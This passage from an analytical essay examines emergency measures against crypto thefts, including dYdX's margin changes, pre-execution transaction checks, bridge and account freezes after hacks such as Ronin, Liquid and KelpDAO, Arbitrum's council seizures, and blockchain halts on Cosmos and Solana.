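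Slow manipulation can also stay within the bounds, as it might have done on dYdX, an exchange where traders bet on token prices with borrowed money. In November 2023, an attacker exploited the exchange's rule for withdrawing profits from open bets. Suppose a trader deposits 100 dollars and bets 500 on a token, which then rises by 50 percent. The position is now worth 750 dollars, and the trader's stake is 350, including the 250 in profit. If the exchange requires a margin of 20 percent, the trader has to leave 150 dollars and can withdraw 200. If the price then falls back to where it started and nobody will buy the position on the way down, the account ends up 100 dollars short.

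dYdX's *Post Mortem on SUSHI and YFI Incident* describes how the attacker did this repeatedly, using the withdrawn profits to open new positions from new addresses while probably buying the same tokens elsewhere to push up their prices. The first target was the token SUSHI. On November 1, staff noticed that more than a hundred accounts had the same source of funds, and raised the margin requirement to 100 percent. In the example, this would have required 750 dollars against a stake of 350, so nothing could have left. Two days later the market had calmed down and dYdX lowered the requirement again. The attacker closed the positions and withdrew 5 million dollars in profit. Even the higher margin could not have prevented that, since it applies only while a position is open.

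The attacker then moved to another token, YFI, whose price rose from about 6,500 dollars to more than 14,000 between November 9 and 17. dYdX raised the margin requirement and tightened limits on position sizes on November 17. The next morning YFI fell by nearly 30 percent in an hour, and the exchange could not sell the attacker's positions fast enough. Its insurance fund paid more than 9 million dollars, about 40 percent of the fund, according to The Block's *DeFi exchange dYdX publishes post-mortem on $9 million November attack* (2024). dYdX's founder, Antonio Juliano, called the higher margins "ultimately not sufficient", as quoted in Blockworks' *Dydx V3 hit by ‘targeted attack,’ linked to YFI price manipulation*.

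Elem and Talmon describe these measures as a de facto circuit breaker, but the measures had no automatic trigger. Staff adjusted the margins by hand and, for YFI, did so after most of the price rise. dYdX later made margins rise automatically during abnormal activity and says this would have cut the attack short. It might have, but YFI rose by only about 10 percent a day on average, so a rule that reacts to sudden jumps could have missed much of the rise. dYdX also planned monitoring over longer periods, which addresses this weakness more directly.

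### Checks before execution

The Credible Layer, built by Phylax Systems, checks transactions before they enter a block. Linea, a layer-2 network, added it to its sequencer in January 2026. Developers write rules, called assertions, about what must never happen to their contract. Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* explains that the sequencer passes a user's transaction to a separate program, which simulates it and compares the contract's state before and after. If the result breaks a rule, the sequencer drops the transaction before it reaches the ledger.

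The developers can protect a contract that nobody can upgrade or pause, because they don't have to change the contract itself. That would have been useful for Balancer's version 5 pools. A rule against sharp falls in the price of a pool's shares within one transaction might have caught the attack, if someone had written it beforehand and the pools had been on a network with such a sequencer.

Euler and three other projects were using the system at launch, according to Linea. Under Euler's rule, a healthy account cannot become open to liquidation in a single transaction. In February 2026, Phylax and the network ZKsync announced a similar system for banks (L2BEAT, 2026).

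Elem and Talmon's claim that the Credible Layer has zero false positives "by construction" is true only in the sense that it blocks exactly those transactions that break a rule. The rule itself can be wrong, as in Linea's own beginner's example. The example is supposed to prevent unauthorized changes of a contract's owner, but its code rejects any transaction that leaves the contract with a different owner, regardless of who sent it. The guide even tells developers to try a transfer with the rightful owner's key and watch it fail, which is a false positive for a developer who wanted to stop only thieves.

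The design post *Credible Blocks* says that each application defines what is acceptable and the system makes no assumptions of its own. Some rules are easy to get right, such as one requiring all account balances to add up to the total supply. Others have the same problem as the outflow limit. Linea's example is a rule that a pool's value must never fall below a threshold "unexpectedly", but code can check only the threshold. If holders of 15 percent withdraw together, they can break this rule just as a theft would. Euler's rule needs care too, because an honest price update can also make a healthy account open to liquidation.

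The checks can also miss attacks, because people write rules only for failures they have imagined and because the checking program can break down. In *feat(l2): integrate Phylax Credible Layer into L2 sequencer* (2026), a proposed code change for another network, the sequencer includes a transaction whenever the check returns an error or takes too long. This keeps the network running if the checker fails, but it also lets through any attack that arrives during the failure.

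## Freezing bridges after hacks

A transfer limit on a bridge only slows a thief down, so somebody still has to close the bridge. Operators have closed bridges after many of the largest thefts since 2021, but this often saved little because the money was already gone.

### How a bridge loses its backing

If a bridge locks 100 ether on Ethereum and issues 100 claims on a second chain, each claim is worth one ether only as long as people expect to be able to redeem it for ether.

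A thief with stolen keys can take the ether directly. If the thief takes 60 of the 100 ether, the remaining 40 have to cover 100 claims. A thief can also forge 60 claims on the second chain and redeem them for real ether. Honest holders lose just as much this way, but the forger has to redeem the claims through the bridge, so closing it before then saves all the ether.

Sometimes a thief robs an application on the second chain, rather than the bridge itself, and wants to move the stolen funds to Ethereum, where they are easier to sell. The funds would leave through the bridge, so its operators may be the last people who can stop the thief.

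Operators can stop outflows so that the bridge releases no more locked assets. This traps any stolen tokens still on the second chain and prevents a run. If 40 ether remain to back 100 claims of one ether each, an open bridge would pay the first 40 claims in full and the other 60 nothing, while a closed one preserves the 40 ether for everyone to share. Operators can also stop issuing new claims, which protects newcomers from paying a full ether for a claim backed by only 0.40 ether. Finally, they can ask exchanges to refuse deposits of the stolen tokens. This can work even after the thief has crossed the bridge, but the exchanges have to recognize the tokens and agree to refuse them.

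### The thefts of 2021 and 2022

Poly Network let users swap tokens between blockchains. On August 10, 2021, an attacker moved about $610 million from it to addresses on three chains. The team noticed within hours and asked exchanges and miners to refuse the stolen tokens. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze $33 million of the stolen USDT, about 5 percent of the total stolen.

Poly recovered the rest through negotiation. A day later, the attacker promised to return the money and claimed to have taken it to expose the flaw. By August 13, Poly had received 340 million dollars, and most of the remainder was in a multisig wallet that Poly and the attacker controlled jointly. Poly received the last of the money on August 25. It called the attacker "Mr. White Hat" and offered a 500,000-dollar bounty and a job as chief security advisor.

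The freeze may have helped the negotiation by showing that such a large sum would be hard to spend. But the attacker also returned hundreds of millions that Tether could not freeze. Other projects can't count on thieves doing the same. Charlie Steele, a former US Justice Department official, pointed out that a private company has no authority to promise immunity from prosecution, so a thief who accepts such an offer still risks being prosecuted.

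In March 2022, a thief took about 625 million dollars from the Ronin bridge in two transactions. The team didn't notice for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. It then closed the bridge. A faster pause switch would have made no difference, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. The locked ether and the claims on it were both public, so a simple program that compared the two every minute would have detected the theft.

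An alarm minutes after the second transaction could not have kept the money in the bridge, but it would have given Circle a chance to freeze the 25.5 million USDC and exchanges six more days to watch for the ether. The exchange Binance later recovered about 5.8 million dollars, roughly 1 percent of the stolen funds. Honest users with claims on Ronin had to wait until late June, when Sky Mavis, the bridge's developer, reopened it after replacing their missing funds.

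The Harmony blockchain lost about 100 million dollars from its Horizon bridge in June 2022. The thieves had two of the bridge's five keys, which was enough to approve withdrawals. Harmony stopped the bridge and notified exchanges the same day, but the thieves already had the money on Ethereum. The bridged tokens on Harmony lost most of their value, and their holders were stuck with them.

A fast freeze would have been most useful at Nomad, a bridge that lost about 190 million dollars in August 2022. After a faulty update, its contract accepted withdrawal messages that had not been proved. Hundreds of people copied the first theft's transaction from the public ledger and put in their own addresses. The thefts went on for a few hours, so a pause halfway through could have saved much of the money. The claims that users held on other chains lost most of their backing. Some of the copycats were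 trying to rescue funds, and Nomad got back about 36 million dollars after offering a 10 percent bounty.

### Closing the exit in time

In November 2025, the Balancer attacker stole tokens on Gnosis Chain, many of which were claims on assets locked elsewhere. The chain's bridge had lost nothing, but its board stopped outflows of several major tokens so that the attacker could not redeem them for the originals. Until the board lifted the halt, users who had never used Balancer could not withdraw those tokens either. The halt did not return anything to the victims, but it kept the stolen tokens on a chain whose community could still act. In December, Gnosis Chain carried out a hard fork involving 9.4 million dollars, according to Elem and Talmon.

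In August 2026, an attacker on the Cronos blockchain borrowed more than 75 million dollars against nearly worthless collateral and moved about 6 million of it to Ethereum before Cronos halted, according to White's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network after attackers claiming to be whitehats take 4,000*. More than nine tenths of the stolen money was still on Cronos at that point. In the Ronin and Harmony hacks, the thieves took the money on Ethereum, so freezing the bridges could not trap it.

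### The Liquid Network

The company Blockstream developed Liquid, a separate blockchain for moving bitcoin quickly. Users lock bitcoin and receive claims on it called L-BTC. Fifteen companies each hold a key to the locked bitcoin, and eleven of them must sign every payment. They pay only to addresses on an approved list, so most people withdraw through a member such as SideSwap, which redeems L-BTC for its customers. The system protects well against stolen keys, but the attacker in September 2026 didn't steal any keys.

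Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions. The software can still check that inputs and outputs balance, but a balanced transaction can create new coins if one of its outputs is negative. *liquid hack* (Narula, 2026) gives the example of a user who spends 10 coins and creates two outputs, one of 4,010 and one of minus 4,000. If the user abandons the negative output, they have created 4,000 new coins. Each output therefore needs a range proof, which shows that the hidden amount isn't negative.

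Checking these proofs is slow, so Liquid's software stored the results. It labeled each result by joining several values end to end, without marking where one stopped and the next began. Different values could produce the same label, just as "12" and "3" join to form the same string as "1" and "23". Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* found that the attacker had planted 68 copies of one proof over 14 hours, apparently so that every node would store it. The attacker also made three small test withdrawals before creating about 4,000 L-BTC with no bitcoin behind them.

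Sawinyh (2026), in *Liquid Network*, reconstructs what happened next on September 6 from the two ledgers:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:53 | The false L-BTC enter a Liquid block, which the independent explorer mempool.space does not accept |
| 14:06 | SideSwap asks the bridge to release 3,996 bitcoin to its customer |
| 14:28 | The bridge pays, leaving about 5 percent of its reserve |
| 16:01 and 16:48 | The bridge pays out another 5.16 bitcoin in two batches |
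| 18:23 | A researcher publicly flags the large payout |
| 20:25 | Liquid announces that it has disabled the bridge |

The attacker took 35 minutes to withdraw the bitcoin, and the announcement came almost six hours later. Including the test withdrawals, the attacker's wallet held 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about 320 million dollars. Liquid also asked exchanges to stop accepting L-BTC. White writes that these steps limited the attacker's ability to cash out. But by then the attacker held ordinary bitcoin, which neither Liquid nor the exchanges' ban on L-BTC could affect, so the steps could only prevent a second theft.

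More signers would not have helped, because even 100,000 of them would have relied on the same faulty check and approved the payment, as Narula points out. A limit on withdrawals would have been more useful. Liquid makes people who deposit bitcoin wait for 102 Bitcoin blocks, or about 17 hours, but it paid out nearly its whole reserve 23 minutes after the request. Signers who applied a rule against unusually large payouts before signing would have refused the transaction. Sawinyh therefore seems wrong to think that such a rule would have saved nothing because the damage was a single transaction. SideSwap later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals.

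Automatically comparing reserves with claims would have worked for Ronin, but it is harder on Liquid because Liquid's supply is hidden. When thieves forged KelpDAO's tokens in April 2026, the total supply on the public ledger rose immediately. For Liquid, Blockstream's explorer estimated the supply by subtracting withdrawals from deposits. After the Liquid theft, it showed about 197 L-BTC against 197 bitcoin, which looked like full backing, while honest users still held about 4,200 L-BTC. A bridge that relied on this estimate to freeze itself would have stayed open. Before the theft, mempool.space's dashboard relied partly on old addresses and showed only 82.4 percent backing when nothing was missing, according to Protos' *Adam Back says Liquid BTC is collateralized after dashboard problem*. An automatic freeze based on that figure would have locked out users for no reason.

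### How Liquid recovered

The attacker claimed to be a group of white hats in a message left in a Bitcoin transaction, and negotiated with Blockstream through such messages for days. Impostors also sent messages, and one thanked the attacker for finding the bug and asked for 3,900 bitcoin at the impostor's own address. Blockstream signed its messages with a published key, which let the attacker tell them from the impostors' messages. The attacker insisted that Blockstream fix the bug first, and returned 3,400 bitcoin on September 7 after Blockstream said it had patched the bridge.

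The other 598.5 bitcoin stayed with the attacker, who demanded that Blockstream pay a 10 percent bounty from its own money. If that meant 10 percent of the amount taken, the bounty was about 400 bitcoin. Sawinyh doubts that the attacker was a white hat, since redeeming 4 L-BTC would have proved the bug as well as redeeming 4,000. 品傳媒's *Liquid側鏈遭駭近2個月後補齊缺口 LBTC恢復1:1比特幣足額儲備* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, reports that Blockstream refused to pay, saying it did not want to set a precedent for extorting open-source developers.

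The gap closed on November 2, when the last of about 600 bitcoin arrived from a source that the federation running Liquid did not name. One of the federation's directors, Samson Mow, said the money came from Blockstream. If so, and if the attacker would have kept the bargain, refusing the bounty cost Blockstream about 200 bitcoin more than paying it would have. That extra cost may be reasonable if it discourages future attackers.

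The hack and the freeze affected honest holders for about two months. After the partial return, bitcoin backed about 86% of L-BTC's face value. Liquid stopped producing blocks on September 7 and resumed on September 9. Users could make transactions again from September 10, but they still couldn't redeem L-BTC for bitcoin through the bridge. Services such as SideSwap offered one-for-one swaps again from late October. The halt also kept people from moving other assets on Liquid, including Tether's USDT, even though USDT kept its backing. Narula notes that users might have grounds to sue even after recovering everything, because some may have lost money while they couldn't trade.

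On the night of November 29, more than 1,800 bitcoin, about 43 percent of the total, left Liquid within hours, according to 21 Milioni di Chiacchiere's *Fuga da Liquid Network?* (2026). The federation said it had authorized these withdrawals, and the reserve still matched the claims, but nobody has explained publicly who made them or why. The payouts were between about 390 and 496 bitcoin each. A cap at half the reserve would have allowed each one and blocked the September theft, but it would have had the same weakness as Ronin's cap on single transactions.

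### Freezable bridges as custodians

Critics say that a bridge somebody can freeze is in effect a custodian. If a group can refuse to redeem a claim, the holder owns that group's promise and not the asset. The developer James Prestwich made a similar argument about Liquid in 2020, after it failed to follow its own specification and left some of its bitcoin within reach of Blockstream's emergency keys. Prestwich told CoinDesk that users had come to depend on trusting the company, and Blockstream replied that the funds had been safe throughout. Courts may also treat the power to freeze as a form of control. The law firm Cravath writes that courts consider evidence of control when deciding who is liable to a platform's users, and that plaintiffs can use a hack to show such control. A team that freezes its bridge in public probably strengthens the plaintiffs' case.

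The critics are right that the keyholders of a bridge like Liquid have custody of the bitcoin, but removing the freeze switch wouldn't change that. Five of the fifteen keyholders can already block any withdrawal by refusing to sign, and the switch just lets them do this quickly. The objection is stronger against a bridge whose contract pays out automatically when it receives a valid proof, because a freeze gives some people a power over withdrawals that nobody had before.

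The power to freeze a bridge can be much smaller than a custodian's. A group that can stop outflows but not redirect them can delay withdrawals, but it cannot take the holders' money. Elem and Talmon's categories suggest narrowing the power further, by limiting the freeze to one token and assigning it to a body with a defined mandate, as on the Gnosis bridge.

This reply works only if the freeze ends. Elem and Talmon warn that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, citing Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Liquid's restrictions also outlasted the shortage. The federation had restored some redemptions when the reserve was full again in early November, but direct redeemers still faced what it called enhanced operational controls. An expiry date like the one on Lido's pauses would make a freezable bridge much less like a custodian.

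## Freezing particular tokens and accounts

Closing a bridge stops everyone who wants to leave, including people who had nothing to do with the theft. A freeze applies to particular tokens or accounts and leaves the rest of the system running. A company can freeze the tokens it issues, but ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so freezing them requires either the cooperation of the people who run the network or the power to replace its code.

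### Stablecoin blocklists

A token contract can keep a blocklist of addresses alongside its list of balances. Before each transfer, the contract checks the addresses involved and reverts the transaction if any of them is on the blocklist. Blocking an address doesn't change its balance or disable the owner's private key, so someone whose USDC is blocked can still spend ether from the same address.

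Unlike Circle's contract, Tether's USDT contract on Ethereum checks only whether the sender is blocked, so a blocked address can still receive USDT but can't pass it on or refund it. Tether can also set a blocked address's balance to zero, which Circle's published code doesn't allow. This lowers the total supply, and Tether can then issue the same number of new tokens to a victim or a government.

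A thief can sometimes move stolen tokens before a freeze takes effect. The signers of the multisig that controls Tether's contract approve transactions on the public ledger, so a thief who watches it may notice a proposed freeze before the last signature arrives. Issuers also can't freeze tokens they didn't issue. Once a thief has swapped stolen USDC for ether, Circle can't freeze the ether, and the stolen USDC belongs to the pool that took the other side of the trade. Blocking the pool would hurt its depositors.

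The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, turns this power into a duty. Under section 4, a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it is technically able to comply with any lawful order, and does comply. Section 2 defines a lawful order as one that a court or an authorized agency issues under federal law and that requires the company to seize, freeze or burn stablecoins or to prevent their transfer. The order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review or appeal. Section 4 also requires issuers to have the technical means to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. Under section 3, American platforms may offer coins from a foreign issuer, such as Tether, only if that issuer can and does comply with lawful orders too.

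Because the definition includes burning, Circle would probably have to change its code to obey some orders. A request from a hacked exchange is not a lawful order, so in the first hours after a theft, before any court or agency has acted, the issuer has to decide for itself whether to freeze the funds.

The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. In June 2026, federal regulators were still proposing rules for issuers on sanctions and money laundering, according to Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2026). But sanctions already lead to freezes. In July, the US Treasury added four addresses on the Tron network to its sanctions on Iran's central bank, and Tether froze about 131 million dollars in them. Gibson Dunn puts the total blocked digital assets tied to the bank at roughly 475 million dollars.

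### Burning and reissuing tokens

StakeWise went beyond freezing after the Balancer theft. It burned the attacker's osETH, StakeWise's token for staked ether, and issued the same amount to itself. This and a smaller recovery of a second token on Gnosis Chain returned a total of 20.7 million dollars.

The project has to both burn the stolen tokens and issue new ones to the victims. Suppose 1,000 tokens represent 1,000 staked ether, and a thief holds 50 of the tokens. If the project only burns those 50, the remaining 950 tokens represent the same 1,000 ether, so every other holder gains about 5 percent at the victims' expense. Issuing 50 new tokens to the victims restores the original supply, so nobody else gains or loses.

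The method works only while the thief still has the tokens. StakeWise recovered about 5,041 of roughly 6,851 stolen osETH, and the attacker had already sold the rest. Burning the sold tokens would have taken them from buyers who may not have known where they came from.

Burning and reissuing tokens is much worse for the attacker than a freeze, because unfreezing can't restore burned tokens. It would be just as bad for an innocent owner. An issuer can correct a mistaken freeze by removing the owner from its blocklist, but after a mistaken reassignment the project has to find replacement tokens, and the new holder may have already spent the reissued ones.

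### Validators who refuse transactions

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui network. A faulty overflow check let the attacker deposit almost nothing and get credit for an enormous deposit. Much of the stolen money was in Sui's own coin and other tokens that no company could freeze.

Sui's validators blocked the attacker's addresses instead. A transaction on Sui takes effect only after validators with at least two thirds of the stake have signed it. Each validator can load a list of addresses whose transactions its software won't sign. If validators with slightly more than a third of the stake load the same list, no transaction from those addresses can take effect. The validators froze the 162 million dollars this way, but the attacker had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum.

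Validators can keep stolen money where it is by refusing to sign transactions, but this doesn't return the money to the victims. Returning it required a change to the network's rules so that validators would accept two prepared transactions from the attacker's addresses without the attacker's signature. Once 90.9 percent of stake had approved the change, the money moved to a multisig wallet whose keys were shared among Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

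The separate vote was a safeguard because it gave people about a week to consider whether the money should move. Validators imposed the freeze within hours, with no such check beforehand. Since a third of the stake is enough to freeze funds, a minority could have done so against the wishes of everyone else.

The Sonic blockchain froze accounts of the Balancer attacker in November 2025, but most of the funds still escaped.

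Researchers at Bybit scanned 166 blockchains in 2025 and found freezing functions in 16 of them. They judged that another 19 could add one with small changes. VeChain, one of the 16, fairly objected to its function being called "hidden", since its blocklist came from a community vote. The objection doesn't change the count, which includes any chain whose code contains a freezing function, regardless of who may use it.

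Such a count can't include every network where somebody can freeze funds. In April 2026, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a layer-2 network, wrote a new function to freeze funds, used it once and removed it.

### The KelpDAO theft and Arbitrum's freeze

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. On April 18, 2026, an attacker used a fraudulent message to take 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO's bridge. The bridge ran on LayerZero, a system for sending messages between blockchains, and relied on a single verifier. LayerZero criticized KelpDAO for using only one verifier, and KelpDAO replied that this was LayerZero's default setting, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). LayerZero's preliminary findings pointed to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

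The attacker deposited much of the rsETH as collateral at Aave, borrowed ether against it and had no reason to repay. This left Aave with bad debt of about 190 million dollars, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* puts it at up to 230 million dollars.

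The attacker kept 30,766 ETH, worth about 71 million dollars, at one address on Arbitrum. No issuer could block it. But Arbitrum's Security Council has twelve members, and nine of them can replace the network's core contracts immediately. One of these contracts is the inbox on Ethereum, which passes messages to Arbitrum and which users can also turn to if the sequencer ignores them. According to the council's own account, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it did three things in one transaction:

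1. It replaced the inbox's code with a version that had one extra function. This function could send Arbitrum a message in the name of any address, without that address's signature.
2. It sent a message in the attacker's name, which transferred the ether to an address ending in 0DA0.
3. It restored the old code.

Either all three steps would succeed or none would, so nobody else could use the function between steps. The council called the result a freeze, but it is closer to a seizure, because the ether left the attacker's address. It was then held at an address for which nobody has a private key, and only Arbitrum's governance could release it.

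The freeze took place at 11:26pm Eastern time on April 20 (03:26 UTC on April 21). By then the attacker had had the money for about two days. The council gave the time as 11:26pm Eastern on April 21, but The Block had already reported the freeze at 12:26am that day. The council seems to have combined the UTC date with the Eastern hour.

Most replies on Arbitrum's forum thanked the council, and several also asked for rules. One commenter, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that used this infrastructure, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen funds. Others asked what evidence would justify such an action, who could request it, and how soon a vote had to follow.

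Six months later, on October 30, the council used the power again. The day after a theft from Binance's wallets, it temporarily upgraded the inbox again to take 8,425 ETH and about 74.6 million ARB from an attacker, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Together, these were worth about $31 million at November 2 prices. ARB is also Arbitrum's voting token, so the attacker could have voted with it in the body that oversees the council. The seizure revived the debate about the council's power, according to Liberal TR Haber's *Arbitrum Council Uses Upgrade Powers to Transfer Funds Linked to Binance Exploit* (2026).

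### Who gets the frozen ether?

After the Kelp theft, Aave Labs and Kelp led a coalition called DeFi United to cover users' losses. Consensys, an Ethereum software company, and its founder Joseph Lubin contributed 30,000 ETH, and the layer-2 network Mantle lent another 30,000. Arbitrum's token holders held a preliminary vote on adding the frozen ether to these funds. When it ended in early May, 182.2 million votes (90.96 percent) were in favor, and nearly all the rest were abstentions.

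Releasing the ether was much slower than seizing it. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP*, the proposal for the release, estimated about 49 days for all the votes and waiting periods. ("AIP" stands for Arbitrum Improvement Proposal.)

While the preliminary vote was still open, families with unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea claimed the money. On May 1, their law firm, Gerstein Harrow, served Arbitrum DAO with a restraining notice, which forbids whoever holds a debtor's property from moving it. According to Unchained, the families held three judgments worth more than $877 million before interest. Some of them were relatives of a minister whom North Korean agents had abducted in 2000. These relatives had won more than $300 million in 2015 and were still trying to collect it, as DL News' *Aave secures emergency hearing to void ‘catastrophic’ restraining order* also describes.

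They argued that if the Lazarus Group had carried out the theft, the ether was North Korean property, and creditors of North Korea could take it. Aave LLC, a company behind the lending application, asked the court to lift the notice, arguing that nobody had proved who the attacker was and that a thief doesn't own what he steals, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026).

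Aave's second point is strong if the attacker stole this ether, but the attacker probably borrowed it from Aave against stolen collateral. Under American law, someone who obtains property by fraud sometimes gets title to it, while a thief would not. The victims could still cancel that title, but the creditors would have more arguments to make.

ForkLog (2026) reports that the notice also treated Arbitrum DAO as a general partnership. Partners can be personally liable for a partnership's debts, so people who voted to release the ether had reason to worry about their own money.

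On May 8, Judge Margaret Garnett of the federal court in Manhattan changed the notice. She allowed the token holders to vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and protected anyone who voted or helped with the transfer. The restraint would still apply after the transfer, and Aave LLC agreed to obey the notice as if the creditors had served it on the company, so it could hold the ether but not spend it. yyctrader notes that the order did not decide who was entitled to the money, or whether the creditors had to post the $300 million bond that Aave had demanded.

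The Arbitrum Foundation then opened the binding vote, quoting the judge's protection for voters in its post on the *[Constitutional] AIP*. Like the seizure, the release required sending an unsigned message through the inbox, because nobody could sign for the address ending in 0DA0. One delegate noticed that the transaction would move 0.05 ETH less than the address held. Another explained that the difference, about a hundred dollars, covered the fee, which could only come from that address. The first delegate doubted that a court would accept this.

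L2BEAT's governance team, in the discussion of the *[Constitutional] AIP*, voted for the transfer and argued that the court had not compelled the DAO to do so. That is only partly true, because although the DAO could have left the ether where it was, Aave's amended *[Constitutional] AIP* says that the court's order forced a change to the plan that token holders had approved.

In mid-May, Garnett postponed a decision on Aave's request to lift the freeze, asked for further submissions and set a hearing for June 5, according to Lee in *New York Court Delays Ruling on Aave Bid to Unfreeze $71 Million*. A month after the theft, neither the victims of the Kelp theft nor North Korea's victims could use the ether.

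### Are narrow freezes harmless?

Arbitrum said the council had acted "without impacting any Arbitrum users or applications". This was accurate for the first few minutes. No one else's balance changed, and the network kept running. Halting the whole network would have trapped the same ether but also interrupted every payment on Arbitrum.

However, a narrow freeze is harmless to bystanders only if it hits the right account. Freezing an account takes more evidence than pausing a contract, because people need to know whose money the account holds as well as that something is wrong. The ledger often gives good evidence. For example, anyone could follow the Kelp attacker's ether from the theft to one address within two days. The evidence gets weaker as the money passes through pools and other people's wallets. If an issuer blocked every address that had received stolen tokens, a thief could get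 strangers blocked by sending them a few dollars. Blocking a shared contract, such as the escrow for agents' jobs, would freeze the money of everyone using it.

The procedure matters because mistakes are likely. Under the GENIUS Act, an order has to name the coins or accounts and be open to review or appeal under the law. Arbitrum's council acted on nine signatures, and commenters could find no published criteria for when it could do so. If the council had frozen an innocent owner's ether by mistake, the owner might have had to win a vote that takes seven weeks to get it back.

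Showing that an address holds stolen money is different from showing who controls it. The council needed only the former to justify a freeze, but it said it had acted with input from law enforcement on the attacker's identity. Identifying the attacker created a problem for the people the council wanted to help, because evidence against North Korea strengthened the creditors' case for taking the ether. Aave therefore argued that nobody had proved the attribution.

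The freeze also gave the creditors somebody to sue. A judge in Manhattan could do nothing about the ether while the attacker held the only key, but after April 20 it was controlled by an organization whose members a court could threaten. ForkLog reports that ZachXBT, an investigator who traces stolen crypto, accused the creditors' lawyers of appearing after every freeze of Lazarus funds with claims unrelated to the hack. But the families are victims too, with valid judgments and no realistic way to collect from Pyongyang.

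Courts can use the same control points on behalf of theft victims. After the October theft, Binance obtained an order from a court in Abu Dhabi's financial zone requiring 18 firms, including Circle, to keep the intercepted tokens frozen. The tokens were worth about 2.85 billion dollars, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026). Issuers and custodians had demanded a formal legal basis before they would return the money. The order protected them, since a firm that hands tokens to the wrong claimant may have to pay twice.

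Both courts dealt with assets that somebody had already frozen. A harder case would be a court ordering a security council to seize funds it had chosen to leave alone. Arbitrum's council could no longer answer that this was technically impossible, because it has now seized funds twice. Its power to replace the contracts was public long before the Kelp theft, but using that power made it much easier to argue that the council could comply, and may also expose its members to more liability.

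The council still had good reason to freeze the ether, because otherwise the attacker would probably have kept all 71 million dollars, leaving nothing for either group of victims to claim. But the council had no plan for the work that the freeze created. In the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion, one delegate who supported the release asked Arbitrum to adopt a standing policy for assets that the council freezes. Such a policy could settle in advance what evidence the council needs, how an owner can appeal a wrongful freeze and who should receive the money, although a creditor could still go to court.

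## Halting a whole blockchain

A freeze has to hit the right account to be useful, but a halt doesn't need that precision because it stops block production and, with it, every application on the chain. Some halts are accidents, where faulty software keeps validators from agreeing on the next block. Others are deliberate, usually because somebody is stealing money or might be about to. The Cosmos Hub, the central chain in a family of linked networks, has had both kinds. Cosmos' *Gaia v17.2.0 Release Notes* describe a fix for a bug that stopped the Hub at block 20,740,970, and its validators halted it deliberately in September and November 2026.

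### Why some chains stop and others keep going

The Cosmos Hub accepts a block only when validators with more than two thirds of the voting power sign it. With 100 votes, a block needs 67. Two conflicting blocks would need 134 votes between them, so validators with at least 34 votes would have to sign both. The ledger can't split in two as long as the validators who cheat hold less than a third of the votes. The drawback, which the designers accepted in exchange for this safety, is that the chain stops when validators with 34 votes stop signing, because the remaining 66 votes aren't enough.

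Bitcoin's designer instead let any miner who solves the next puzzle add a block without waiting for the others to sign. If 90 percent of the mining power disappeared, blocks would come about every 100 minutes instead of every 10, until the software made the puzzles easier.

Ethereum combines the two approaches. Every 12 seconds, one validator can add a block, so the chain grows whenever that validator is online. But a block becomes final only with the support of validators holding two thirds of the stake. If too many validators are offline, blocks keep coming but don't become final, and the network gradually cuts the offline validators' deposits until those online hold two thirds of the stake again. In May 2023, Ethereum twice stopped finalizing blocks, once for more than an hour, but people could still make payments.

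These designs determine who can stop a chain. Operators with slightly more than a third of the votes on the Cosmos Hub can halt it by turning off their machines. If 90 percent of Ethereum's validators did the same, a block would still arrive every two minutes on average, so a thief could still move stolen funds. Nearly all validators would have to shut down to stop Ethereum, and the few who refused would earn the fees. Anyone who wants a stop switch on Ethereum or Bitcoin therefore has to build it into something smaller, such as a contract, a token or a bridge.

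### Solana's accidental halts

Solana is a fast blockchain that needs votes from two thirds of its stake to finalize blocks. It has come to a complete stop six times since September 2021:

| Start | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2021 | About 17 hours | Bots flooded the network during a token sale |
| April 30, 2022 | About 7 hours | Bots flooded it again while trying to buy digital collectibles |
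| June 1, 2022 | About 4.5 hours | A bug in a feature for sending signed transactions later made validators disagree |
| September 30, 2022 | About 8.5 hours | A faulty validator produced two versions of a block, and a bug kept the others from settling on one |
| February 25, 2023 | Almost 20 hours | An oversized block circulated endlessly and clogged the network |
| February 6, 2024 | About 5 hours | A bug put nearly all validators in an infinite loop |

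As of December 2026, the February 2024 outage appears to be Solana's most recent. CryptoSlate's *Solana outage was caused by infinite loop bug previously seen on devnet* cites nine outages and more than 150 hours of downtime before it, while the table lists five outages and fewer than 60 hours. The higher count probably includes periods when Solana was slow but still running.

The outage of February 2023 began as a slowdown. According to the Solana Foundation's *02-25-23 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report*, a malfunctioning validator sent out an abnormally large block, services that forward blocks between validators kept sending pieces of it in circles, and finality fell behind. When the last final block is about 160 seconds old, a Solana validator stops including users' transactions and includes only votes. This circuit breaker for the whole chain keeps users from relying on payments that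 may never become final.

The operators suspected a recent software upgrade and tried to go back to the old version while the network was running. That didn't help, so they restarted the network by hand with the old version. Investigators later traced the problem mainly to the forwarding services. They found that no finalized transactions of economic value had been lost.

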